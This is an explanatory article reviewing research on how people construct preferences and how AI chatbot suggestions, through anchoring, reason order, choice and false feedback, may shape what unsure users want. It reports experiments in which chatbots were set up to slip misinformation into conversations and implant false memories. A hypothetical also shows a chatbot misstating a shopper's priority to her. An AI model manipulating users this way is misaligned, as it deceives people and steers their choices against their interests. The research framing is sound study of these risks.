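# How AI Suggestions Influence People Who Are Unsure What They Want

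## What it means to be unsure of what you want

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to what a person types. People ask them for advice as well as information, often before they know what they want, such as when they are deciding which laptop to buy or whether to change jobs. A suggestion at that stage can help them work out what suits them, but they may also come to want what it suggests mainly because it came first. Psychologists and economists studied how people form preferences long before chatbots existed, and most of the terms for describing how an AI adviser may influence people come from their work.

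Someone who has never hiked asks a chatbot to recommend boots, giving her size, her budget and a colour. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses this case to criticise shopping assistants, whose designers mostly assume that customers can state their preferences in full if asked enough questions. This customer cannot, because she does not realise that boots run narrow or wide, or that lug depth (the depth of the tread on the sole) affects which ground she can safely walk on. She cannot usefully answer a question about lugs until somebody explains what they do.

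### Five ways of being unsure

A shopper who is unsure which boots to buy may only lack facts about the options. If she wants a waterproof pair and does not know which of the two on her screen is waterproof, one line of a specification sheet would be enough for her to rank them. Lug depth is harder because she has never considered it. The sheet may list the depth in millimetres, but the number is no use to her until she learns what the feature does and decides how much she cares about it. The features that people have not formed a view on vary from one shopper to the next, as Saracay and colleagues found when they asked people about sweaters.

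She may instead be torn between values. The sturdier pair protects her ankles better but costs $90 more, and she cares about both safety and money but cannot say how much of one she would give up for the other. An indifferent person cannot name a favourite either, but a small discount usually distinguishes the two cases. Five dollars off the brown pair is enough to decide between brown and grey if she is indifferent, but it hardly helps when she is torn between safety and money.

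She may also have a weak preference. She leans towards leather and would say so if asked, but she would not be surprised to end up choosing synthetic boots that afternoon. Whether people with weak preferences are easier to influence is a question for experiments. A person can be unsure in several of these ways at once, and the mixture changes as she talks. For example, she may never have thought about lugs until the chatbot explains that deep ones grip mud but feel clumsy on pavement. She may then be torn between wanting grip on mud and wanting easy walking on pavement.

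### What evidence can and cannot check

A belief is something a person takes to be true, and evidence can show it to be right or wrong. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a thing, person or policy, which researchers usually measure on a survey scale. A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. A value is a standard, such as safety or thrift, that a person applies to many choices. Economists also use "value" to mean roughly what someone would give for a particular thing. The hiker may believe that a boot is waterproof, like the brand, prefer one pair to another and value safety. A chatbot could change one of these without changing the others.

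Suppose a shopper who has no view about how much boots should weigh asks a chatbot for advice. If it tells her a boot is waterproof, she can test that by standing in a stream. But if it mentions weight first and she comes to want the lightest pair in the shop, she has no earlier preference about weight to compare with her new one. She can still check whether the new preference rests on a false belief, such as that light boots last longer, or conflicts with something she cares about more. However, two different rankings can both pass these checks. If the chatbot had begun with ankle support, she might have bought a heavy pair and been just as content.

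### Are preferences stored or constructed?

Standard economic theory assumes that people already have preferences before anyone asks about them. A person can compare any two options (her preferences are complete), she doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (they are transitive), and she chooses the option she ranks highest. The way she is asked should therefore not affect which option she prefers. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990, reprinted 2006), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, call this assumption procedure invariance. It requires that someone who prefers A to B also ask a higher price to part with A than with B.

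In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) uses three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, just as people might read their own preferences with some error, like a thermometer. The second calls them as they are, just as people might know their preferences the way they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic agrees with the third view, that people construct their preferences while choosing instead of retrieving them from memory, at least when the choice is complex, important or unfamiliar.

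The best-known evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). The paper used pairs of bets like this one, designed to have almost the same expected value (the average result over many plays).

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

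In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw six pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. The students picked the safe bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet.

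This pattern can cost a person money. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below it. Someone who followed those averages on the pair in the table would value the long shot at $7.50 and the safe bet at $3.88. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for $7.50, let him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for $3.88. He would have lost $3.62 without either bet being played, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

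Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people approach the two tasks. A price is a sum of money, so a person setting one starts from the sum she could win and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually not far enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight. When the experimenters pressed one student, he said his estimate of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". Later work that Slovic reviews supports this account as a partial explanation. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money.

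The students probably did care which bet they got. They had rated the strength of each choice from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. Careless slips also explain little. The experimenters calculated that slips should produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other, but 42.5% of responses were reversals of the predicted kind and only 3.1% were the opposite kind. When 14 students played for real money, after long individual instruction, six always reversed where the theory predicted they would and five sometimes did.

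Economists tried hard to get rid of the effect. Slovic recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the original work and still found reversals after correcting for them. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent about gambles, but someone buying her first boots gets only one attempt and no feedback until after she has paid.

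The pattern also appears outside gambling. In one study that Slovic describes, 67% of people asked to choose between two road-safety programmes took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. The researchers inferred from these answers which programme each person would have chosen, and only 4% of the inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives. The form of the question thus changed how people weighed lives against money. In an earlier study, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until they called them equal, then choose between them in a later session. Even after calling the options equal, people tended to choose the one that was better on the more important feature, such as typing quality rather than typing speed.

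In *Value Elicitation*, Fischhoff (1991) argues that the disciplines that ask people about their values start from different assumptions about what there is to find, so they run different risks of reading too much or too little into an answer. He opens with two survey questions. One asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The other asks them to think of the last time in the past month that they tired easily, and to say what they would have paid to be rid of the tiredness that one time. Most people have probably wondered whether they are happy. Hardly anyone has put a price on an episode of tiredness, but respondents can still give a figure. A researcher who treats that figure as a settled valuation reads too much into it, though dismissing it entirely may mean missing a real dislike of being tired.

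Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people often lack well-defined preferences because their mental capacity is too limited to work out in advance how they would rank everything they might be offered. They therefore build a preference when they need one, using whatever strategy suits the task. Hard trade-offs add to the difficulty, and Bettman and colleagues give the examples of price against safety in a car and length against quality of life in medical care. The strategies Slovic lists are relying on the most important feature, ignoring whatever the options share, and bringing in a new consideration that makes one option look clearly better.

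If this is right, nobody can ask about an unformed preference in a completely neutral way. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, because the measurer helps build the preference instead of uncovering it. The paper proposes a "building code" for people who do this work. A chatbot that asks the hiker whether she cares more about weight or grip would also be helping to build her preference.

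### Why many preferences are stable

Experience can give people stable preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, contrast two parents shopping for a pushchair. The father-to-be notices that some are heavy and some light, but cannot tell whether heavy means stable or just awkward. The mother has already owned a heavy one and wants a light one. She knows that weight matters most to her and looks at nothing else. Hoeffler and Ariely think the economists' account fits the mother fairly well and the psychologists' account fits the father.

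Hoeffler and Ariely tested how people go from being unsure of what they want to having settled preferences. They used unpleasant noises, which nobody has a history of buying. The noises differed in loudness, length and how much listeners earned for hearing them. In a group of students who had heard sample noises beforehand, about 35% of early choices contradicted the ratings they gave at the end of the session. By the last of 45 choices, the share had fallen to 21%. Students who had practised on easy pairs, in which the noises differed only in pay, later expressed stronger preferences than those who had practised on real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely report that they were also less consistent, though the groups' total numbers of contradictions did not differ significantly. The difference in confidence is the firmer result, and it counts against treating confidence as proof of a settled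 preference.

Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, goes further and argues that researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions from rather unusual tasks. In his view, much of the evidence reflects how hard it is to judge a feature in the abstract. A shopper may not know whether a "medium" pillow will suit her until she has slept on it. Simonson calls what she discovers an inherent preference, and he expects such preferences to show most when people experience the object. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), objects that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear, that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences, and that context can shape the experience as well as the prediction. If the chatbot's emphasis on lightness also affects how the hiker feels about her boots on the trail, her satisfaction is weaker evidence that light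 boots were right for her all along.

The same disagreement appears in current work on AI. Saracay and colleagues say that users construct preferences, but in their formal model each simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and the conversation only makes the shopper aware of which of its features matter. This is closer to Simonson's view that people discover preferences they already have. Giving every conversation a right answer is a reasonable simplification for testing shopping software, but it leaves out cases in which a different conversation would have produced a different and equally good preference. The evidence suggests that preferences are stable for familiar purchases but constructed for a first purchase with several unfamiliar features, probably around a few dislikes the person already had.

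### How studies measure a change

Researchers usually test whether advice changes people's minds by randomly assigning some people to receive it and others to a control group that does not. Measuring the same people before and after is not enough. In another experiment by Hoeffler and Ariely, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as microwaves and bicycles. Half chose between them and half only read the descriptions. All of them then estimated how much each feature mattered and gave a margin of error for that estimate, and did so again after seeing a further product. The margins narrowed between the two measurements, mostly among the students who had only read the descriptions. Without a control group, a researcher could easily credit some treatment with a change that came from seeing more products and answering twice.

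Scales differ between studies, so researchers often express a change as a fraction of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. On the four-point strength scale that Lichtenstein and Slovic used, the average rating was 2.94 and the SD was 0.95, so advice that raised the average to 3.13 would have an effect of 0.2 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, the same effect is a shift of 5 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. For choices, the usual unit is the percentage point. If 40% of the control group and 50% of the advised group pick the light boots, the effect is 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 25%.

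These figures are averages, so they don't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot. Survey scales also don't distinguish between the ways of being unsure. The hiker might mark the midpoint because she is torn, because she is indifferent or because she has never thought about the matter. If preferences form under questioning, asking for her view before the advice arrives may create the preference whose formation the researchers hoped to observe. Researchers can avoid this by skipping the first measurement and comparing only the two groups' final answers, provided the groups are large enough for random assignment to have made them similar.

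## How a suggestion can become a preference

A hiker who reads "Have you looked at lighter boots?" now has light boots in mind, though she may never have thought about weight before. A suggestion influences a person by putting an idea or option before her without giving reasons for it. An argument, by contrast, gives her reasons she can inspect and reject, such as that heavy boots will tire her legs on a long route. Information gives her a fact she can check, such as a weight of 900 grams. A command ("buy the light pair") tells her what to do, and she can obey it without coming to want the boots. A default is the option that takes effect if she does nothing, such as a pair the shop has already put in her basket, and it can work through inertia alone.

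One sentence can have several of these effects. "Most people on that trail wear light boots" gives information, perhaps begins an argument, and also brings light boots to mind. To isolate the effect of suggestion, researchers keep the options the same and change something that gives people no reason to prefer any of them, such as a random number or the order in which people think of pros and cons. If people's preferences then differ, reasons cannot explain the difference.

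### From hypnosis to ordinary choices

The scientific use of the word "suggestion" owes much to Hippolyte Bernheim, a physician in Nancy, France. In the 1880s he argued that hypnosis was only suggestion acting on a capacity that every brain has, while his rivals in Paris treated it as a symptom of hysteria. Some of Bernheim's patients responded to suggestions without being in a trance. He asked one man, who was awake but used to being hypnotized, to close his hand, and told him he could not open it. The man tried and failed.

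In *The Psychology of Suggestion*, Sidis (1898) objected to Bernheim's claim that every idea is a suggestion, because the word would then no longer describe a particular kind of influence. He also objected that Bernheim's evidence came from people who were unusually easy to influence, so it could not show that healthy people respond in the same way. Sidis defined suggestion more narrowly, as a process in which an idea intrudes into the mind, meets some opposition, and is accepted uncritically, after which the person acts on it almost automatically. He also distinguished direct suggestion, which tells a person plainly what to do, from indirect suggestion, which works through an object, a gesture or a hint.

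Sidis tested nineteen healthy volunteers. He laid six coloured squares under a black card, which the volunteers looked at for five seconds. When he removed the card, they had to immediately take whichever square they liked. In each trial, he had singled out one square in some way.

| How Sidis singled out one square | Trials in which people took it |
|---|---|
| Set it in an odd position | 47.8% |
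| Gave it an odd shape | 43.0% |
| Used a cover of the same colour | 38.1% |
| Put it on a larger square of another colour | 30.4% |
| Had the volunteer discuss its colour beforehand | 28.8% |
| Called out its place in the row | 19.4% |

Someone choosing at random would pick any given square about 17% of the time, so calling out a square's place had almost no effect, while putting it in an odd position nearly tripled its share. In his introduction to the book, the psychologist William James summarized the rule Sidis drew from his experiments, that suggestions must be veiled when people are awake but work best when open under hypnosis. The results with the squares support a more modest conclusion, that an oddly placed square catches the eye and people in a hurry may have taken whatever they were already looking at. They also had no reason to care which square they got, which makes them more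 like an indifferent shopper than one torn between safety and money.

Later psychologists kept the distinction between direct and indirect suggestion. According to the 1924 textbook *Fundamentals of Social Psychology*, a direct suggestion draws an adult's attention and prompts him to judge it against his experience, while a child has little organised experience to judge it by and responds almost as readily to direct suggestions as to indirect ones. Psychologists also kept the finding that people respond to suggestion while fully awake, but they dropped the hidden "subwaking self" that Sidis believed received the suggestions. They had little success in finding a single trait of suggestibility. Yielding to a leading question, which the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson later modelled, is different from feeling one's arm rise when a hypnotist suggests it. Research on choice now focuses on narrower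 processes, and experimenters have studied four of them closely.

### How a first number affects what people will pay

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself, even when it is irrelevant. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, worth about $70 on average. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then named the most they would pay. A random draw could make either answer binding, so they had good reason to answer honestly. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

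More than 95% of the same students put a higher price on the keyboard than on a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the general level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense. They explain it by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single figure. A student might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone asks whether she would pay $25, she could say yes or no. Once she has said yes, she treats the matter as settled, so a better bottle must be worth more than $25.

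The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products, so Ariely and colleagues had people price an unpleasant noise after hearing a sample of it. In one experiment with 132 people, one group first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third saw no figure. The 50-cent group then asked for an average of 60 cents to listen again, and the 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents. The gap did not close over nine rounds, though by then everyone knew what the noise was like.

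The first number also had more influence than later ones. Forty-four students heard three different noises, each paired with a question about a payment of 10, 50 or 90 cents. Half saw the figures in rising order and half in falling order. By the third noise, when everyone had seen all three figures, those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though the most recent figure should have pulled each group the other way. Sidis had found the opposite with letters. When he showed people nine letters and asked them to write down whatever came to mind, they wrote the last letter in 190 of 300 trials. The last letter is probably the freshest in memory, whereas a first price sets a precedent that people try to stay consistent with.

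These results don't show that an anchor changes which things people like more. In another of the noise experiments, students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste, and their anchors did not affect the ranking. An anchor could still decide a purchase, since a student willing to pay $56 would buy a $40 keyboard and one willing to pay $16 would not. Anchors can also shift a trade-off that involves no money. People who had first considered a choice between one minute of noise and a vinegary drink would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

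In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor recite poetry and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The version students heard largely determined whether they then offered money or asked for it, so it affected whether they treated the recital as a pleasure or a chore. The size of anchoring effects on prices is less certain than the keyboard figures imply. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found a much weaker effect.

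### The order in which reasons come to mind

Unlike a random number, an option usually comes with reasons. According to query theory, the order in which people think of those reasons affects their preference. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan set out the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain why people ask more to give up a mug they own than others will pay to get one. The usual explanation is that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases.

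Query theory explains preferences through memory. A person deciding what a mug is worth silently asks herself a series of questions, one at a time, such as what is good about having the mug and what is good about having the money. She thinks of more and richer answers to the earlier question, partly because recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall. Owners tend to begin with reasons for keeping the mug, while buyers are more likely to begin with reasons for keeping their money, so they arrive at different prices for the same mug.

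Johnson and colleagues had people who were selling or buying a mug list their thoughts while deciding, then scored the order. The score runs from 1, when all the favourable thoughts come first, to −1, when all the unfavourable ones come first. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both groups tended to begin with the mug's good points, but sellers did so more consistently.

The prices people had in mind could have caused the difference in their lists, rather than the reverse, so the researchers changed the order of the thoughts. When sellers began with the thoughts that come naturally to buyers, and buyers with those of sellers, the price gap shrank or disappeared. Changing only which question came first also produced a similar gap among people who did not own the object.

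This makes the theory relevant to advice, because the hiker does not own any boots yet. A chatbot that mentions a light pair may prompt her to think first about the advantages of light boots, just as a seller thinks first about the advantages of her mug. By the time the hiker considers ankle support, fewer reasons for it may come to mind. However, the experimenters told people which kind of thought to write down first, and a passing remark probably directs someone's thoughts less than that.

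### Liking what one has chosen

If the hiker then puts the light pair on her shortlist, choosing it may make her like it more. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as toasters and radios, let each of them choose one of two items to keep, and then asked them to rate the goods again. On average, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, most clearly when their first ratings of the two were close. Psychologists explained the change as a way to reduce the discomfort of giving up something that also had good points.

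The explanation lasted for half a century before Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's liking has changed, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman's settled liking is 6 for the toaster and 5 for the radio, but on the day of the study she happens to rate both at 5.5. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose between them. She takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates the two again, her answers will on average be close to 6 and 5, about a point apart. Her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed, but the new gap makes it look as though choosing changed her mind.

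Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the options twice before choosing. The option they later chose still rose in the second ratings relative to the one they rejected. Part of the change in Brehm's design must therefore come from imprecise measurement, and the design cannot show how much.

Other researchers have designed studies that avoid this flaw. One method is to run both orders and count only the extra change among people who made their choice after the first rating and before the second. Another is to use a choice that can't reveal what people already like. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed by too quickly to read, but the screen showed no destinations. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the places they thought they had picked, but not to places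 a computer had picked for them. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, pooled studies free of the flaw and found a moderate effect. Choosing does seem to increase liking, though by less than the uncorrected studies of the previous half century implied.

### Defending a choice one never made

If believing they chose something is enough to make people like it more, falsely telling them they chose it should work too. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces in photographs. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Wu (2026) writes in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. For the rest, they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they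 had not made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

False feedback about a choice can change what people choose later. In a 2014 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people given such feedback became more likely to pick the face they had originally turned down when they chose between the same faces again. This suggests that people who explain a choice they did not make are not always just being polite or confused. Chen and Risen's objection does not explain the result, because if a choice only reveals an existing liking, people should have kept favouring the face they had really picked. In another study that Wu cites, false feedback about people's political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote.

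When researchers reversed people's answers about moral issues, the participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, compared with 13% of swapped faces. This may be because people find it easier to spot a false report about something they already had views on, though the tasks differed in other ways.

Wu tried the method on judgments about unfamiliar text. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair, a task AI companies pay people to do to produce training data. After four of the 20 choices, Wu used the next page to show participants the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

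One participant picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about how bright the object was.

The 91% figure probably overstates how often people were unaware. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had selected. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the trick, and nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also matched the answer the person had actually chosen, as if the person had kept part of their original judgment.

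Many of the choices were probably close calls. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They also could not see the original pair when they wrote their reasons. The study therefore shows how readily people will justify a weak judgment that someone attributes to them, but Wu did not test whether they later preferred the swapped answers.

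### When a chatbot changes what people remember

A chatbot can give a false account of something by mixing an error into an otherwise accurate conversation. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read and then assigned them to one of five conditions. One group did nothing further, two read an AI-written summary, and two discussed the article with a chatbot. One summary and one chatbot were honest, while the others mixed false details with true ones. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had significantly higher rates of false recollection.

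*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) adds that each condition had 36 people and that the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether a point had appeared in the article, ten on real points and five on the false ones. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot also remembered the fewest real points and were less confident about them than people in the honest conditions.

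Pataranutaporn and colleagues state that the misleading summary increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. The stronger result for conversation agrees with an earlier experiment by an overlapping team. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and some then answered a chatbot's misleading questions about it. Those who did formed over three times as many false memories as people who answered no questions, and the number had not fallen a week later. In one exchange, the chatbot suggested that the robbers had come by car, although they had walked. When the participant agreed, the chatbot confirmed the answer, repeated it and explained why it mattered, whereas a written summary cannot respond to a reader's mistake.

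These experiments measured beliefs about an article and a video, not what people wanted. They are relevant to preferences because people reason from what they remember. A hiker who wrongly remembers reading that heavy boots cause blisters has a reason to avoid such boots, and she may not know that the claim came from a chatbot.

### One suggestion, followed through

No experiment has followed a single suggestion through anchoring, the order in which thoughts come to mind, choosing and false feedback in turn, so this example is hypothetical. A hiker tells a chatbot that she needs boots for a week in the hills and has not settled on a budget. The chatbot replies, "Have you considered something light, like this pair at $210?" It gives no reason to want light boots.

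The $210 price may affect her first. If she would have paid anything from $100 to $220, it falls inside her range, and thinking about it could raise the amount she is willing to spend. A pair at $170 may then seem moderate. If she had arrived with a firm limit of $130, the $210 price would probably have made little difference. In either case, the price gives her no reason to prefer light boots to heavy ones.

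The word "light" may do that by prompting her to think about what light boots would be good for. She soon has several answers: her legs will tire less, the boots will dry faster, and she can wear them in town. She thinks of ankle support later and comes up with fewer reasons for it. She adds the light pair to her shortlist and leaves out a sturdier pair she had liked almost as much. After choosing, she will probably rate the light pair a little higher than before and the sturdier pair a little lower.

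When she returns to the conversation the next day, the chatbot begins, "Since low weight is your priority," although she only agreed to look at a light pair. If she misses the difference, as most people in the choice-blindness experiments did, she may explain why weight matters to her, and she may be more likely to choose light boots the next time she compares two pairs. Unlike the people who received the wrong photograph, she can scroll up and read what she wrote.

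## Why uncertainty should make people easier to persuade

The claim that unsure people, such as a hiker with no fixed budget, are easier to persuade rests on premises that could be false. For the claim to hold, people must differ in how sure they are of what they want, and have some sense of how sure they are. When they are unsure, they must give less weight to their own view and more to a suggestion. They must also regard the suggestion as informative, since someone who takes it for a sales pitch has little reason to follow it, however unsure she is. Researchers have tested each premise in studies that involved no AI.

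### Averaging a view and a suggestion

Suppose the hiker rates how much she wants light boots at 50 on a 100-point scale. Her uncertainty about this rating forms a bell curve centred on 50, and the less sure she is, the larger its standard deviation (SD). A friend who has walked with her suggests that 70 is more accurate. She treats the friend's rating as a second estimate of the same preference, with an SD of 10.

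If the two estimates err independently, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance (the SD squared):

new view = (precision of view × view + precision of suggestion × suggestion) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

The suggestion has a precision of 1/100, or 0.01. If the hiker's own SD is 20, her view has a precision of 1/400, or 0.0025. The suggestion then gets 80% of the weight, so she moves 80% of the way from 50 to 70.

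| SD of her view | Precision of her view | Weight on the suggestion | New view | New SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0025 | 80% | 66 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 50% | 60 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 20% | 54 | 4.5 |

In every row, the hiker also ends up surer than she was. If she began with an SD of 20, a second friend as reliable as the first would then move her only 44% of the way to his figure. Her final view would be the same whichever friend spoke first, because the formula ignores order. In the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues, by contrast, the first sum of money affected people's prices more than later ones did. Averaging can therefore explain why unsure people move further, but not why a first suggestion has special influence.

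### Do people know how unsure they are?

Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether her decision is the best one for her, given what she knows. To measure it, Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people to put a price on a gamble, then asked how certain they were that its true value to them lay within 50 cents of that price. People reported some doubt about more than 80% of their decisions on gambles. Those who reported more doubt also gave more variable answers when they saw the same problem again, which suggests that the reports reflect real doubt.

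Doubt also moved people's answers predictably towards the middle. Compared with people who had less doubt, those with more priced gambles higher when the chance of winning was low and lower when it was high. Enke and Graeber explain this as a weighted average of the answer a person works out and a middling default they would give without thinking. The arithmetic resembles the hiker's, with the default in place of her friend's figure. When the researchers made the problems harder, for example by writing the chances as algebraic expressions, both the doubt and the pull towards the middle grew.

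Social psychologists study a similar feeling called attitude certainty, which is how sure a person is of her own attitude. In *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty*, Tormala and Clarkson give the example of two consumers who like a new restaurant equally but aren't equally certain of their opinions. Psychologists group certainty with importance, knowledge and other features under the term attitude strength. Strength is different from extremity, so even a mild liking can be strong. Strong attitudes tend to last, resist attack and guide what people do.

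Some people who answer a survey question may have no attitude on the subject. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many of them had answered more or less at random, and called such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make fairly stable opinions look random.

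John Zaller offered a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have many thoughts about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer an interviewer's question by averaging whichever come to mind first. A hiker with three thoughts in favour of light boots and two against would usually, but not always, say that she wants them. A suggestion that reminded her of one more advantage could change her answer that day without changing her other thoughts. It couldn't work this way on a person with a true non-attitude, who would have no thoughts to be reminded of.

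### Do unsure people move further?

De Martino, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017), in *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments*, tested the averaging model by having people rate 210 Amazon products, such as headphones and mugs, and say how confident they were in each rating. The participants then rated the products again with real customer reviews on the screen. They had a reason to answer honestly, because they would receive one of the products and were more likely to get one they rated highly. Their ratings moved further towards the reviewers' average when they had been less confident in their first rating and when there were more reviews, as the model predicts.

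The analysis covered only 18 people. Random error in the first ratings could also explain part of the result about confidence, as it could in Brehm's study of toasters and radios. Low-confidence ratings probably contain more of this error, so they would tend to move closer to the reviewers' average even if people ignored the reviews. But random error would not explain why ratings moved further when there were more reviews.

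People became less confident when the reviews differed widely from their first rating, even though under the simple formula any second estimate should make a person surer. A shopper who finds that hundreds of buyers disagree with her may start to doubt her own judgment. If so, a surprising suggestion could leave her more open to the next one.

People who report doubt also seem more willing to take expert advice about their own preferences. *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2022) describes an experiment in which 153 people chose between food-delivery vouchers they could use that day and ones they could use later. The researchers then told them that several academic economists recommended the later voucher in every choice. They added that the right choice depended on each person's own preferences, and that they neither encouraged nor discouraged following the advice.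 About a third of the participants revised their choices. Those who had reported any doubt beforehand were 16 percentage points (80%) more likely to do so than those who had reported none.

Enke and Graeber's result comes from a working paper later superseded by Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023). The study did not change how unsure people felt, so those who felt unsure may have differed in other ways, such as being more eager to please. Experiments that change confidence directly give better evidence of cause and effect. *Confidence Modulates the Conformity Behavior of the Investors and Neural Responses*, a study of crowdfunding, cites several in which researchers lowered people's confidence and found that they relied more on others.

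Young people's choices about money show a similar pattern. *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* (Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021) studied nearly 800 people aged 14 to 24, who chose between a smaller sum that day and a larger one later. They then learned a partner's preferences by guessing the partner's choices and seeing the right answers, and chose for themselves again. Younger participants shifted further towards the preferences of the partner, who was in fact a computer program. They were also less certain of their own preferences, which accounted for the effect of age.

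Reiter and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the choices themselves, using a model that already assumes unsure people learn what they want from others. The strong correlation they found between uncertainty and shifting is therefore less convincing than if they had measured uncertainty separately. They also acknowledge that people could become surer of their preferences because they have become less open to influence, rather than the reverse.

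### Why trust matters as much as doubt

An unsure person who distrusts the source may hardly move. If the hiker gives the suggestion an SD of 40 instead of 10, she moves only from 50 to 54, even though her own SD is 20. She moves as far as someone who trusts the suggestion (an SD of 10) but is four times as sure of her own view (an SD of 5).

Trust is central to Gisli Gudjonsson and Noel Clark's 1986 model of how people respond to police questioning. They argued that a person becomes suggestible when she is uncertain of the answer, trusts the interviewer's intentions, and believes that the interviewer expects her to know. A witness who cannot remember the colour of a car may therefore accept "It was red, wasn't it?" from an officer she trusts. She is more likely to resist if she suspects a trick or feels free to say that she does not know.

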